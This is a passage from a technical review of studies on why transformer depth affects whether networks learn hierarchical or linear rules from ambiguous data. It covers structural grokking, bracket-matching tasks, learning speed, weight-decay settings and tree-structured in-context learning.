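Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. When one kind of sentence dominated, most runs settled on the rule it favours. With more even mixtures, more runs kept fluctuating, and those that settled could settle on either rule. For example, when 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, the stable runs were split between the two rules.

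The researchers then varied how many different syntax trees the centre-embedded sentences had, while keeping the number of sentences the same. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to familiar structures. With 5 to 20, training fluctuated and results differed between random seeds. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the general hierarchical rule.

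These results suggest that structural grokking, in which a model changes its rule late in training, may occur because some training sentences favour the linear rule and others favour the hierarchical one. The researchers found that without this competition, models learned one rule immediately. Ahuja and colleagues found evidence of the same competition inside the networks. Attention heads that together followed the linear rule remained throughout training, even after the network as a whole mostly followed the hierarchical rule. These heads disappeared when the researchers added questions that could be answered correctly only by using the hierarchical rule.

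Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis used only one depth for each task, so their results are not direct evidence about the effect of adding layers. But they affect how to interpret the inverted U in the English experiments, because those networks trained on a mixture of sentence types, which makes seeds disagree. The share of successful seeds at each depth could therefore change with the mixture. Repeating the experiment with mostly centre-embedded sentences would show whether the best depth stays the same.

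### How quickly one layer learns

On ambiguous data, the rule a network learns first has an advantage. A one-layer network may therefore miss the hierarchical rule because it learns that rule too slowly, even if it could eventually learn it.

In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in speed between one-layer and two-layer networks on a task with no nesting. The networks predicted the next number in sequences where each number is a fixed combination of earlier ones, such as the sum of the previous two. All sums wrapped around at 127. In some versions, the network had to work out which of several combinations a sequence followed. In others, a label identified the combination, or some numbers were missing.

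One-layer networks learned these tasks but took many more passes through the data than two-layer networks did. They also seemed to represent the combinations differently. A linear classifier could identify the current combination from the second layer of a two-layer network, but it was close to chance on the first layer and on one-layer networks, even though the one-layer networks made accurate predictions.

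Some sequences also allowed a shortcut. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the last number minus the one four places back. The shortcut uses two numbers instead of three, but it doesn't work for the first prediction because it needs four earlier numbers. Chen and colleagues found that when a shortcut became available early in the sequence, networks learned it readily but struggled to learn the original rule. When it became available somewhat later, networks learned the shortcut before the original rule. Giving the first prediction 40 times its usual weight suppressed the shortcut.

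EQUAL-COUNT could persist in one-layer bracket networks for a similar reason, although it makes no errors on the training data. But speed alone can't explain why the two-layer networks learned NESTED. They tended to reach it later than other networks reached EQUAL-COUNT, and if learning stopped at the first rule that worked, they would not have gone on to NESTED.

The same study shows how easily slow or failed learning can be mistaken for a limit on what a network can represent. A two-layer network that had to infer the combination learned only two combinations when it trained on all of them together. When the researchers introduced new combinations one at a time, two-layer networks learned as many as five. Four-layer networks learned ten this way and needed fewer passes than two-layer networks to learn the same number.

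### Training settings that look like effects of depth

Deeper networks can also fail because the training settings do not suit them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* tested networks without attention on modular addition. All five four-layer networks failed, although some with two and eight layers succeeded. The eight-layer networks had a different design and were twice as wide.

Another experiment in the same study shows that four-layer networks can learn the task. All five did so with a width of 512, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. At the original settings, changing only the activation function, the step that processes each unit's output, allowed two or three of five to succeed. The study attributes the failure in this comparison to weight decay so strong that the networks couldn't even learn their training examples.

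The useful range of weight decay was narrow. For four-layer networks of width 512, a value of 0.001 worked best, 0.00001 was too weak for them to generalise within 400,000 steps, and 0.002 prevented them from learning the training data. The study also trained transformers, but only with one layer, and these used a different optimiser and needed much stronger weight decay.

The inverted U could have a similar cause if the best settings for transformers also change with depth. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately at each depth would test this. In the bracket experiments, the effect of weight decay did change direction with depth.

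The evidence on speed and stability is indirect, because neither the number sequences nor modular addition involves a choice between a linear and a hierarchical rule that both fit all the training data.

### Hidden variables arranged in a tree

Extra layers may help only when the data have a particular kind of structure. Raj and Reddy (2026) studied this in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* with a task in which each example pairs a list of numbers x with an output y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights form a hidden vector θ that stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences. The network has to estimate θ from the examples and predict the output for a new x.

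Raj and Reddy fixed the total amount of information that attention could pass on. A one-layer network could combine the examples into M numbers at once, while a network with M layers produced one number per layer. The deeper network could use earlier numbers to choose what to measure next, but the one-layer network had to choose all M measurements in advance.

Whether this helps depends on how θ varies. If θ follows a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, how much each measurement reduces the uncertainty doesn't depend on its result. The best set of measurements is therefore known in advance, and extra layers don't help.

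In the other version, θ describes a path through a binary tree with eight levels and 255 branching points, each with its own entry in θ. Only the eight entries on the path are non-zero, and the sign of each shows which branch to take next. A deep network can measure the first branching point, follow the sign to the next one and repeat. A one-layer network has no earlier measurements to show which points are on the path. It can combine all the points on a level into one measurement, but the signal gets weaker as the levels get wider. With this method, noise hides the path after about three levels, compared with nearly six for the step-by-step method.

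Trained networks matched the main predictions. With a Gaussian θ, the one-layer and deep networks had about the same error. With the tree, deep networks had lower error than one-layer networks with the same total number of measurements, but higher error than the hand-designed step-by-step method.

Raj and Reddy also tested whether the deep networks used earlier results to select later measurements. They took the attention keys a network had computed for one path and inserted them while it processed another. The error rose most when the two paths separated near the top of the tree and they replaced the keys from an early layer onwards. This is good evidence that later layers used information about the path so far. The main experiments used a simplified form of attention without softmax, but the advantage of depth also appeared with standard attention.

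The two-layer algorithm for Dyck-1 is broadly similar, since the second layer uses results from the first. But in Raj and Reddy's theory, depth helps because there is a tight limit on how much information attention can pass on. The one-layer bracket networks had enough capacity to pass on the entire string, so the theory gives no reason for them to fail. It also concerns the lowest error a network can achieve, and NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT have the same error on ambiguous data, so it can't explain why training favors one over the other. The theory doesn't explain why networks beyond a certain depth should do worse, either.

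### Which explanations have been tested across depths

Most studies that compare depths use tasks with a single correct rule, and most that use ambiguous data keep the depth fixed.

| Explanation | Study | Layers | Did the training data fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity in the weights | Wang and Murfet | 3 | Yes |
| Training objective | Ahuja and colleagues | 2 to 16 for objectives other than language modelling | Yes |
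| Simpler grammar | Ahuja and colleagues | 2 to 12 on the less varied data only | Yes |
| Sentence types and variety | *Sometimes I am a Tree* | 6 for questions, 4 for tense | Yes |
| Speed of learning | Chen and colleagues | 1 and 2 | No |
| Stability of training | *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | 2, 4 and 8, without attention | No |
| Tree-like hidden variables | Raj and Reddy | 1 compared with several | No |

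Wang and Murfet's experiment would be one of the easiest to extend, because researchers could also train one- and two-layer networks on the altered bracket data. If extra almost equal strings led one-layer networks to learn NESTED, their usual tendency to learn EQUAL-COUNT would clearly be a learned bias. If they still learned EQUAL-COUNT, training them on strings on which the two rules give different answers would show whether they can learn NESTED at all.
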